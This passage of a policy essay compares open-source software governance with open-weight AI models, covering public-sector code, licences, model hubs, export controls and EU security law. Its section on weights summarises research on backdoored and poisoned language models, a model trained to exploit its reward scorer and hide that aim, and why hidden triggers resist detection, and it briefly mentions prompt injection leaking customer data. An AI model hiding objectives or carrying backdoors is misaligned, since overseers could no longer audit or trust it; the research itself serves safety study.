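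The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for public bodies' software, conceded as much on 14 May in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, but still told public bodies to keep code open by default. GDS reasoned that most of the danger comes from weaknesses and slow repairs, that attackers can find weaknesses without the source, and that a team may leave faults unfixed because hidden code feels safe. Under the guidance, a team that wants to close its code should record who might attack, what publication would add and how harm could realistically follow, and should review the decision periodically. Every public system should have a named owner, a way to report vulnerabilities, automatic checks and deadlines for patches. GDS says a team that cannot meet these conditions needs more staff or should shut the system down, and that secrecy is not a substitute.

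This advice is sensible, but GDS offers no measurements to support its central judgement that access to source code usually gives attackers only a small advantage.

The government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* provides some evidence. Officials from nine organisations spent a month searching public code with frontier models and recorded 407 findings. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. Because the code was already public, officials could send it to AI companies with little extra review. The officials repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. That is reassuring, but critical weaknesses had been publicly visible, and some had gone unnoticed.

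According to Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane used Claude in the autumn to examine 349 public codebases from 33 organisations and found problems in two thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working login credential in its public code for 18 months. GDS argues that publishing code does not create weaknesses, but its minimum standard forbids publishing passwords because doing so does create one.

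NHS England has not changed course. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for free software, reported in November that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, including at least 152 since the start of September. Government scans had identified 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments by December, according to *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (The i Paper, 2026). Officials had planned to extend the scans to closed systems, so the total may include vulnerabilities in those systems as well as in public code.

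### What outsiders can learn from weights

An AI tool that finds a security flaw in Firefox can identify the lines of code responsible. A file of model weights has no such lines, so neither people nor AI tools can review it in the same way.

Outsiders can still learn a lot from open models. They can test a downloaded model as often as they like without the developer's permission, and other researchers can repeat their tests years later on the same weights. The provider of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

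They can also study what happens inside the model. As a model reads and writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity h. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used this to study a strange fault. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They took an open-weight Qwen model with this fault, averaged its internal activity during bad answers and during good ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction d. Scaled to length one, it can be removed from the activity as the model runs:

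h(new) = h − (h · d) d

Here h · d measures how far the activity points in that direction. Removing that direction from the activity largely stopped the bad behaviour, and removing the same direction also worked on versions trained on different bad examples. Outsiders could not do this with a closed model available only through an app. However, the researchers had produced the fault themselves and knew what they were looking for.

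In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told about its hidden aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is good evidence for openness, though it concerns one model and four teams. It supports publishing the weights and training data together more than publishing weights alone, because the successful teams could also search the data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

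It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers added 250 doctored documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. That was enough to make models of each size produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. The behaviour was harmless, and it is unclear whether an attacker could plant something more complicated with so few documents. But a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably never have triggered it. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments and the trigger consists of three, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years.

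Someone with the weights can search more cleverly, for instance by calculating which inputs push the model towards unusual answers, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that nothing is hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal, and that for some simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights will not reveal it either. Nobody has proved the same about inspecting the weights of a large language model, but there is no dependable way to show that one has no backdoor.

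### Why outsiders can merge code but seldom weights

Linus's law depends on people contributing repairs as well as finding faults. In open-source software, they do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that they ask a project's maintainers to add. Nobel and colleagues give the example of Intel and AMD, rival chip makers that both send changes to the Linux kernel so that it runs well on their hardware. These changes benefit everyone who uses Linux.

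A maintainer can check such a change because it is small and readable. The request shows which lines the contributor added and removed, so reviewers can work out what they do. Automatic tests check that the rest of the program still works. If AMD changes one file and Intel another, the maintainer can usually accept both.

Suppose instead that two people improve a model with weights W. One fine-tunes it to write better French, which changes the weights by ΔA, and the other to do better arithmetic, which changes them by ΔB. The developer could try to combine them:

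W(new) = W + ΔA + ΔB

Both changes may alter the same weights. If the first raises a weight by 0.04 and the second lowers it by 0.03, together they raise it by 0.01, a change neither contributor tested. The developer cannot tell from the numbers whether the French has survived or whether one contributor has hidden a backdoor. The only way to check is to test the whole model again, and the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to include.

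Nobel and colleagues conclude that nobody can contribute to an open-weight model through pull requests, because nobody can confidently predict the effect of a change without understanding the training data and experimenting with it. This is slightly overstated, since hobbyists on Hugging Face combine fine-tuned models by adding their changes together, and some of the results score well. But they work by trial and error and produce separate models instead of improving a shared one. Nobel and colleagues add that a company that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the developer to fix it, just as a customer of a closed model would.

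### Models with published data and training code

Projects that publish their training data and code avoid part of this problem. Olmo, for example, is a language model whose training data anyone can download. A tool called OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds where wording from Olmo's output occurs in that data. If Olmo makes a false claim, a reader can sometimes find the web page it may have come from. Matching wording does not prove that the page caused the answer, but it gives the reader a place to start investigating.

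Marin, which Stanford researchers launched in 2025, goes further and accepts contributions. Anyone can propose an experiment by submitting a change to the training code or the choice of data, and others can criticise the proposal before the project runs it. This is close to how Linux works, because people review a readable recipe rather than a list of weights. But testing a change is much more expensive than in Linux, because its full effect appears only after a new training run. Projects therefore try most ideas on very small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones.

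Publishing a model's training data does not make all of its behaviour traceable. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate long lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before, although a reviewer who read every line of the data would have found no mention of owls and nothing wrong. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it may be uncommon in practice.

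## Who keeps control of an open technology once it has spread?

Anyone may copy Linux, but very few people can change the version that everyone else uses. An open-source licence grants the right to copy, modify and redistribute code, but not control of the project's name, its update system or the authority to accept changes. The organisations behind Linux, Android, Chrome and Firefox have all kept control through some of these. Developers of open-weight models have several of the same means of control, but few of these means affect someone who runs a private copy.

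### Linux: maintainers, a licence and a foundation

Linus Torvalds still makes the final decision on what enters the official Linux kernel. A programmer with a change to the code for a network card sends it to the maintainer of that part, who may pass it to the maintainer of a larger part. That maintainer then asks Torvalds to include it. A company that dislikes a decision can keep its own version, but it then has to add every later improvement and security fix itself, so most companies would rather get their changes accepted.

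Nobody, including Linus Torvalds, can make the Linux kernel proprietary. Thousands of people hold copyright in the parts they wrote and contributed them under the GPL, so a new licence would need their consent. Any of them can also sue anyone who breaches the licence. In 2004 the German programmer Harald Welte won an injunction in Munich against Sitecom, which sold routers containing Linux code without offering customers the source code. Welte could discover the breach because the routers were on sale in shops.

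The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit funded by technology companies, employs Torvalds and manages the Linux trademark. It is based in the United States, so it has to obey American sanctions. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the kernel's list of maintainers, citing "compliance requirements". Torvalds defended the decision. Another maintainer later explained that lawyers had advised excluding people whose employers were under American sanctions.

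The Russian developers lost their say over the official version of Linux, though they kept all their rights under the GPL and could still download, change and publish the software. American sanctions thus affected who could run the project, but not the copies of Linux already in Russia.

### Android: free code and conditional apps

Google controls Android mainly through apps that the open-source code doesn't include. Outside China, few people want a phone without the Play Store or Maps, and Google licenses these only for devices that pass its compatibility tests. The tests help developers by letting them write one app that runs on thousands of phone models. But for years Google also imposed conditions that had little to do with compatibility.

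In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over three kinds of agreement, described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026). Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store had to preinstall Google Search and Chrome. They also had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. Finally, Google shared advertising revenue with some manufacturers and mobile networks if they preinstalled no rival search service on an agreed range of devices. A lower court annulled the finding on revenue sharing in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026.

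The ban on unapproved versions made the right to fork Android almost useless to any manufacturer that also sold ordinary Android phones. The open-source licence allowed the manufacturer to try an incompatible version on one model, but Google could then withhold its apps from all the manufacturer's other models. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone with Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Google, which considered Aliyun an incompatible version of Android, had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer. The Court of Justice accepted that agreements containing such a ban could limit the market for incompatible versions and so strengthen Google's dominance. By then, Google had already responded to the 2018 decision by lifting the ban for devices sold in Europe.

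### Developer verification

Google is now extending its control to people who distribute apps outside its store. Keverenge (2026) observes in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that the freedom to install anything from anywhere has always been a selling point of Android. Under "developer verification", app developers must prove their identity to Google and register each app. Devices that come with Google's apps, known as certified devices, will no longer install unregistered apps in the normal way.

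In August 2025 Google planned to apply this rule to every app on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. But the launch on 30 September covered only apps from seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi, according to Android Developers' *Android developer verification building a safer ecosystem together*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the rule will apply worldwide from January 2027, again starting with the seven stores. Google will then extend it over several months to all other sources, including websites and catalogues of open-source apps.

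Google says that registration takes less than ten minutes and that registered apps already account for over 99 per cent of installations. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without showing government identification, but can share their apps with at most 50 devices. Phone owners can also allow unregistered apps. According to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), they must turn on a hidden setting, prove that they own the phone, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours, then return to the setting and allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. The delay is a sensible defence against fraudsters who talk a victim through installing malware, since few could keep the victim persuaded for a whole day.

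The owner can opt out by following these steps, so the campaign Keep Android Open is wrong to warn that Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out". The campaign also quotes F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, which calls the rule an "existential threat". F-Droid's concern is better founded, because many of its volunteer developers may not want to identify themselves to Google, and casual users may give up when they learn they have to wait a day.

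The rule applies to devices running Android 7, released in 2016, or later. Google can therefore change what people can easily install on phones they bought ten years ago. But it cannot do this on uncertified devices, such as those in the BadBox 2.0 network, so the rule does not cover the worst known case of malware on Android devices.

### Chrome and Firefox

Anyone may copy Chromium, but Google does most of the work on it and decides what enters the official code. In 2024 Google began to withdraw an older extension interface that the most powerful ad blockers relied on. Other companies that build browsers from Chromium could keep the interface only by maintaining it themselves, which Brave did for a few extensions. Maintaining such differences takes more work over time, because Google now publishes a new version every two weeks and the other company has to fit its changes into each one.

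Google's power to distribute Chrome mattered as much as its control of the code. Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project and led it for more than 25 years, describes in *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026) how Google advertised Chrome on its heavily visited pages, tuned its other products to work well with it and made it the default browser on Android phones. Firefox lost users over the years and now has a small share. Baker believes it can compete with Chrome as a product, but not with all of Google's resources. She has an obvious interest in this explanation, and Chrome also had technical advantages when it appeared in 2008, such as keeping a crash in one tab from closing the whole browser. Still, even Microsoft, which had far more money than Mozilla and its own operating system to distribute a browser with, announced in 2018 that it would rebuild Edge on Chromium.

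Firefox belongs to the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, which holds it through a wholly owned company with no outside investors. Baker contrasts this with OpenAI, whose operating company has investors who expect a return. Mozilla's structure protects Firefox from a buyer who might want to close it, and the foundation also controls the name. From 2006 to 2016, the Linux distribution Debian called its copy of the browser Iceweasel, because Mozilla did not allow the name Firefox on versions with changes it had not approved. Mozilla still depends on Google for most of its income, because Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

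### Licences and names on open-weight models

Open-source licences govern how people share code, while many open-weight licences also restrict what people do with a model. These restrictions are very hard to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms forbid military use. Meta said it had not authorised this, but it could not take the weights back. Meta learned of the use only because the researchers had published a paper. Welte could inspect the routers because they were on sale, but someone who uses a model privately sells nothing that a copyright holder could buy and inspect.

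Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, identifies further obstacles to controlling models through licences. Usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and somebody has to pay for the lawsuit. Terms may conflict or be ambiguous. Strict terms may also drive people to models with looser ones, even if those models are less safe. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* found that about half the models on Hugging Face had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do. It also found that custom licences with restrictions on use were becoming more popular.

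A licence has more effect on a large company than on a blackmailer, because the company sells its products openly and has money to lose in court. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, warn that Llama's licence is explicitly revocable and that Meta can attach stricter terms to later models or stop releasing them. A company that builds its business on Llama therefore has reason to keep on good terms with Meta.

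A trademark gives a developer even less control over a model than over a browser. Meta can insist that models built from Llama carry the Llama name, and another developer could forbid others to use its model's name, but neither rule affects how a model behaves. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, then published the result as R1 1776. It did not need DeepSeek's approval, because R1 has a permissive licence.

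### Model hubs and cloud hosts

Model hubs can remove a model, hide it from searches or suspend the account that uploaded it. Partnership on AI points out that these penalties depend on user accounts, so they work better against uploaders than downloaders. Hubs also cannot monitor models that people run at home or disable copies that people already have, as with Civitai's models of real people. Removal by the original publisher can achieve even less. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page from Hugging Face, and other users soon uploaded copies of the model to the same site.

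A hub could review each model before publishing it, as Google does with apps in its store. Partnership on AI warns that this would be difficult because developers often upload many unfinished versions, and that approving models may make a hub look more like a publisher than a neutral platform. Reviewers would also find it much harder to recognise dangerous weights than a dangerous app, unless the uploader advertised what the model was for.

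Cloud hosts have far more control, because they run the model on their own machines. Like the developer of a closed model, they can log requests, filter answers and cut off customers. Hugging Face could have done this with the LameHug malware.

Control over access can pass to companies that have never trained a model. Mozilla notes that the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, which many developers use to reach open-weight models. But Stripe will not gain the kind of power Google has over Android, because developers can get the same weights from another host.

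### The software around the model

A language model only turns text into more text. A program called a harness gives it memory and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and carries out the steps in its output. Krikorian argues that control over AI is moving into the harness. One developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line on the same open model, and the harness determines what each product can access, remember and do. He compares customers who depend on a closed harness to farmers who own their tractors but depend on software the manufacturer controls. Android is a closer parallel because the operating system is open, but many apps depend on Google's proprietary background services.

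Tan and colleagues describe how companies are already drawing programmers into closed harnesses. The cheapest way to use a leading coding model is often a subscription that works only in the model developer's own harness, and using an open harness instead can cost several times more. The closed harness also records how programmers correct the model and which answers they accept. These records are valuable for training the next model. Developers of open-weight models seldom receive such records from the many people who run their models elsewhere.

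Common standards make it easier to switch between models. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, so that the maker of a calendar app, for example, does not have to write a separate connector for every model. Baker thinks there is still a danger that developers will tie a model closely to their own harness and make independent harnesses irrelevant, much as Microsoft absorbed whole categories of product into Windows.

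| Means of control | In earlier open-source software | For open-weight models | Does it reach a private copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The GPL makes distributors of modified code share it | Some licences also forbid certain uses | In law, but seldom in practice |
| Name | Debian had to rename Firefox | Models built from Llama must carry its name | No |
| Accepting changes | Torvalds, Google and Mozilla decide | The developer decides what the next version contains | No |
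| Distribution | Google's store and web pages | Model hubs | Only before the download |
| Online services | Google Play services | Cloud hosts | No |
| Updates | Chrome's updater; new rules for old Android phones | None for downloaded weights | No |
| Connecting software | Few close equivalents | Harnesses and stored memory | Only if the user picks a closed harness |

Someone who runs a model privately can write a harness or download an open one. If that person breaks the law, the police can still investigate, but the developer, the hub and the host can do very little.

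### Chinese models and the missing revenue

A developer that cannot control old copies can still influence what people use next, especially if a few companies supply most of the models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of downloads from Hugging Face, measured this concentration across 851,000 models. One of its measures was the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

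HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI's combined share of the market for open AI models had fallen steeply since 2022. Most of the lost share went first to independent developers and online communities, and later to Chinese companies.

Concentration by country can be high even when no single company dominates. Baker cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in the past year, more than American ones. If ten Chinese companies shared that figure equally, they would add only 0.017 to a concentration index calculated by company (10 × 0.041²), but 0.168 to one calculated by country (0.41²). The country figure matters if the Chinese government can direct all ten companies. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best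 models.

Chinese models lead in use as well as downloads. Mozilla found that seven of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight models from China. DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

The developers of open-weight models earn little from all this use. Krikorian writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4 per cent of the money, a contrast Mozilla also uses to promote its report. "The world's AI work" is an exaggeration, because Business Standard (2026) describes the third as a share of the text that OpenRouter processed by late 2025. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* also used OpenRouter data, but put open models at about 20 per cent of use and 4 per cent of revenue. It says OpenRouter handles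 nearly 1 per cent of worldwide spending on paid access to language models through software. These data leave out ChatGPT's subscribers, who mostly use closed models, and everyone who runs open weights privately, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The lower usage figure fits the revenue figure better. If closed models have 80 per cent of use and 96 per cent of revenue, their average price relative to open models is

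(96 / 80) ÷ (4 / 20) = 6

which matches the Linux Foundation's finding that closed models cost six times as much. With open models at a third of use, the same calculation gives a ratio of 12. Krikorian's contrast therefore probably combines figures from different periods. On either figure, open models earn much less than their use would suggest.

Linux has never earned much from licence fees, but it flourished because companies that made money from servers, phones and advertising paid programmers to improve it. They shared the cost, and none of them could end the project by leaving. A leading open-weight model usually depends on one company, which pays for the entire training run and has to recover the money. If that company keeps its next model closed, users have only the old weights to build on.

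### What the right to fork is worth

Open-source developers who distrusted a project's owner have forked it, meaning they copied the code and continued the project independently. The American company Oracle acquired MySQL, a database that began in Scandinavia and had become popular around the world. As Baker recounts, some of the founders worried about Oracle's plans and forked the code as MariaDB under a separate foundation. A company that sold products based on MariaDB later struggled and ended up with a private equity firm, but the foundation still had the code and carried on.

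A fork can also work technically but fail commercially. In 2019 the American government barred companies from supplying the Chinese phone maker Huawei without permission. Huawei had plenty of engineers and could keep using Android's open base, but its new phones came without Google's apps, and their sales outside China collapsed. In China, where people did not use Google's apps, Huawei could build its own ecosystem.

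Someone who forks an open-weight model has an advantage that Huawei lacked, because a model works without its developer's online services. The harder problem is keeping it competitive. By Mozilla's estimate, open-weight models double the length of task they can complete every 3.9 months. If that continued for a year, new models would manage tasks about eight times as long as a model left unchanged:

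2^(12 / 3.9) ≈ 8.4

Fine-tuning and better tools would make up part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Eventually the owner of the fork would need to train a model from scratch, which takes data, thousands of chips and people who have done it before.

Tan and colleagues argue that this breaks an assumption behind open-source software, that a competent contributor with an ordinary computer can use, change and redistribute it. They compare open-weight AI to a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide. The comparison suits the largest models better than small ones, which people already run on laptops and phones. But even professional developers find open models harder to get into production than closed ones. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, developers' projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often.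 Developers most often blamed the cost of hardware (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent), while only 17 per cent cited poor model performance.

Public money could give more people the means to fork. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for training open models and also for the computers and staff that run and improve them. Europe has already trained many models on public supercomputers, but it divided its computing time among so many national projects that none had enough to train a leading one.

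### Baker's six layers and the exit plan

Baker describes the licence as only the first of six layers that determine whether an open project lasts. The others are the technology, the team, collaborative development and governance, products that people choose to use, and an organisation that takes responsibility for the work. Mozilla's code was open from 1998, but many institutions became interested only in 2003, within weeks of the Mozilla Foundation's launch.

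Most open-weight models lack the fourth layer. A Mozilla volunteer invented Firefox's tabs without asking anyone for permission, and they became standard in every browser. Mozilla also expected its decision-makers to "wear two hats". A programmer employed by a company could spend the day on the employer's needs, but had to decide what entered Firefox in the interest of the whole project. People outside DeepSeek or Alibaba have no such role in the next DeepSeek or Qwen. They can build on a finished model, but they do not learn how the developer chose the data or why it made the model behave as it does. About 2.5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face are built on Qwen, according to the Open Source Initiative.

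Baker therefore advises European governments to adopt such a model only with an exit plan. In collaborative software, she writes, the right to fork is itself a credible exit plan because outsiders already know the code. She also warns against forking too readily, since every fork divides the community and can make the versions incompatible. Running a Chinese model on European servers removes the risk that somebody will switch it off, but its users do not learn how to maintain or replace it by running it.

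Users of closed models need an exit plan even more. In June 2026 the American government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for several weeks on national security grounds. A hospital that relied on one of them would have had to find a substitute at once, while a hospital with downloaded weights could have carried on. Krikorian advises developers to store the system's memory in a format that other software can read and to keep a second model ready for use. That advice would serve as the core of a plan, but the hospital should also keep its own test questions and fine-tuning examples so that it can adapt and check a new model quickly.

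Baker's experience is most useful for this kind of planning and for the many smaller models that a public body could afford to build. It is less useful for the largest models, because good governance does not provide the money for their chips. She admits that how to finance these models for public benefit is an open question.

### Developers and users

Governments and companies can make exit plans, but most people who use AI never choose the model. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open source failed in the same way. The free software movement that preceded it wanted to give freedom to computer users but ended up giving it to developers. Kelkar does not regard this as a betrayal, because in the first decades of computing the users were often research laboratories that wrote or modified their own programs and could make use of source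 code. Bell Labs licensed Unix for as little as $150 to universities, which adapted it to their needs. Computers later spread to people who do not program.

The history of Linux shows that manufacturers can keep control of devices that run open-source software. TiVo, an early digital video recorder, ran on Linux, and its manufacturer published the source code as Linux's licence, the GPL, required. But the device checked its software and would not run any version that the owner had changed. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, released a new version that prohibited this practice in consumer products. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, kept the kernel under the old version, so manufacturers can still sell locked devices that run it. The owner of an Android phone may have the legal right to study its Linux kernel but no practical way to replace it.

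Kelkar expects people who want an alternative to the big AI companies to face the same choice. For now they agree on using open weights, but some want independence for researchers while others want cheaper products or national self-reliance, and these aims will eventually conflict. A caller to Krikorian's nurse-advice line gains little from the model being open, because she cannot see the company's instructions to the model and may not know which model it is.

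However, the argument is too pessimistic about small models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. They did not need to learn to program, and the model will keep working if its developer closes down, but someone who makes fake nude pictures at home can have the same independence.

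## Which laws made for open software fit open-weight models?

Governments have regulated freely copied software since at least the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption code as a weapon. More recently, the European Union has decided who is responsible for faults in programs that volunteers give away. Those rules suit open-weight models fairly well when the harm comes from faults. But laws written for open-source software do very little about a criminal who already has the weights, and the history of encryption helps to explain why.

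### Encryption code as a weapon

In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence. Netscape and Microsoft made a strong version of their browsers for North America and a weak one for other countries. The weak version used secret keys of 40 bits, and the strong one used keys of 128. An attacker who can test a billion keys a second needs

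2⁴⁰ / 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds

to test every 40-bit key, or about 18 minutes. Testing every 128-bit key would take about 10²² years. Many websites went on supporting the weak encryption long after the restrictions ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the code and the academic paper about it, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. He would also have had to register as an arms dealer, according to EFF, the digital-rights group that represented him when he sued.

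In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another precisely. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. The export rules let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. An application that reached the president could wait there indefinitely, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority found the rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, but gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a processor executes.

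The decision is famous but has no legal force. The full court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule, according to Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Two other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech. One of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, so the government can sometimes restrict even protected code.

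By then the government had relaxed its rules. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government by email. Since 2021 they have had to send that email only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. The 2000 change came about partly because of Bernstein's lawsuit, but also because American companies were losing sales to foreign ones and online shops needed strong encryption.

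### Are weights speech?

Weights resemble object code more than source code. Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect their distribution, because people use them to run a machine, not to exchange ideas. He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because they convey information about themselves. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over, so the same argument would make every padlock a form of speech.

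Other lawyers disagree. One article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that when a chatbot names Paul as the best Beatle, no human is expressing that opinion to another, but that some laws about models could still be unconstitutional.

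Rozenshtein's argument is convincing for most downloads, since people usually download weights to run them. It is weaker for scientists who examine weights to learn how a model works. He answers that weights are still mainly instructions to a computer, even if they are also a kind of scientific data. He accepts that a restriction could violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game could violate the rights of players.

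Officials who want to license releases may face a court challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they class restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. Going by Bernstein's case, these might be published criteria, a short deadline and a right to go to court. A compulsory test with those protections would be much easier to defend than the export rules of the 1990s.

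### What export controls can still reach

American export rules generally exempt technology already published for anyone to obtain. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, kept to this principle when it created an export category for model weights. The category covered only closed models, with a threshold that the law firm Perkins Coie puts at 10²⁶ calculations during training. The framework also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model.

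The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It formally abolished the category for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The government has found another way to control closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreign Anthropic employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel. The department had long advised companies that using software on a remote server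 is not an export, and a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power it claimed in the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Whether or not the letter was lawful, it took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models itself. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the letter would have changed nothing for people who had already downloaded them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the general point in its subtitle, which says that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

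Computing power is one such chokepoint, because a developer needs it to train the next model. Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced chips in data centres in other countries. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3.2, scores about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to

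12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of similar speed, which would be about five months with 760 chips. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to train another model of that size in months, but much larger ones would take years. It cannot affect models they have already published, and it restricts developers of closed models in China as much as developers of open ones.

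Controlling the open models themselves would be harder. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access, and that people inside the United States could still misuse it. Another Just Security article warns that if American developers stopped publishing weights, universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead. The encryption rules had a similar effect in the 1990s.

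### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, gives unpaid contributors, supporting organisations and commercial sellers different duties for keeping software secure, even if they all work on the same code.

The Act imposes no duties on programmers who contribute fixes to someone else's project, or on people who publish open-source software without making money from it.

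An "open-source software steward" is an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A typical steward is a foundation that looks after a widely used library. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities, but the authorities cannot fine it.

A company counts as a manufacturer if it sells software or gives it away to make money from it in other ways. Google would therefore be the manufacturer of Chrome, which is free. Manufacturers must design their products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also check the components they use, including open-source ones, and if they fix a component, they must share the fix with whoever maintains it. They can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide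 turnover, whichever is higher.

As of December 2026, only part of the Act applies. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

These rules would have suited Log4j well. They would have placed no new duties on the volunteers who wrote it, but would have required each company that sold a product containing it to know it was there and install the patch. A company that sells an assistant built on an open-weight model is in much the same position. If a malicious web page can make the assistant send out customers' data, the company has to deal with the flaw, whoever trained the model.

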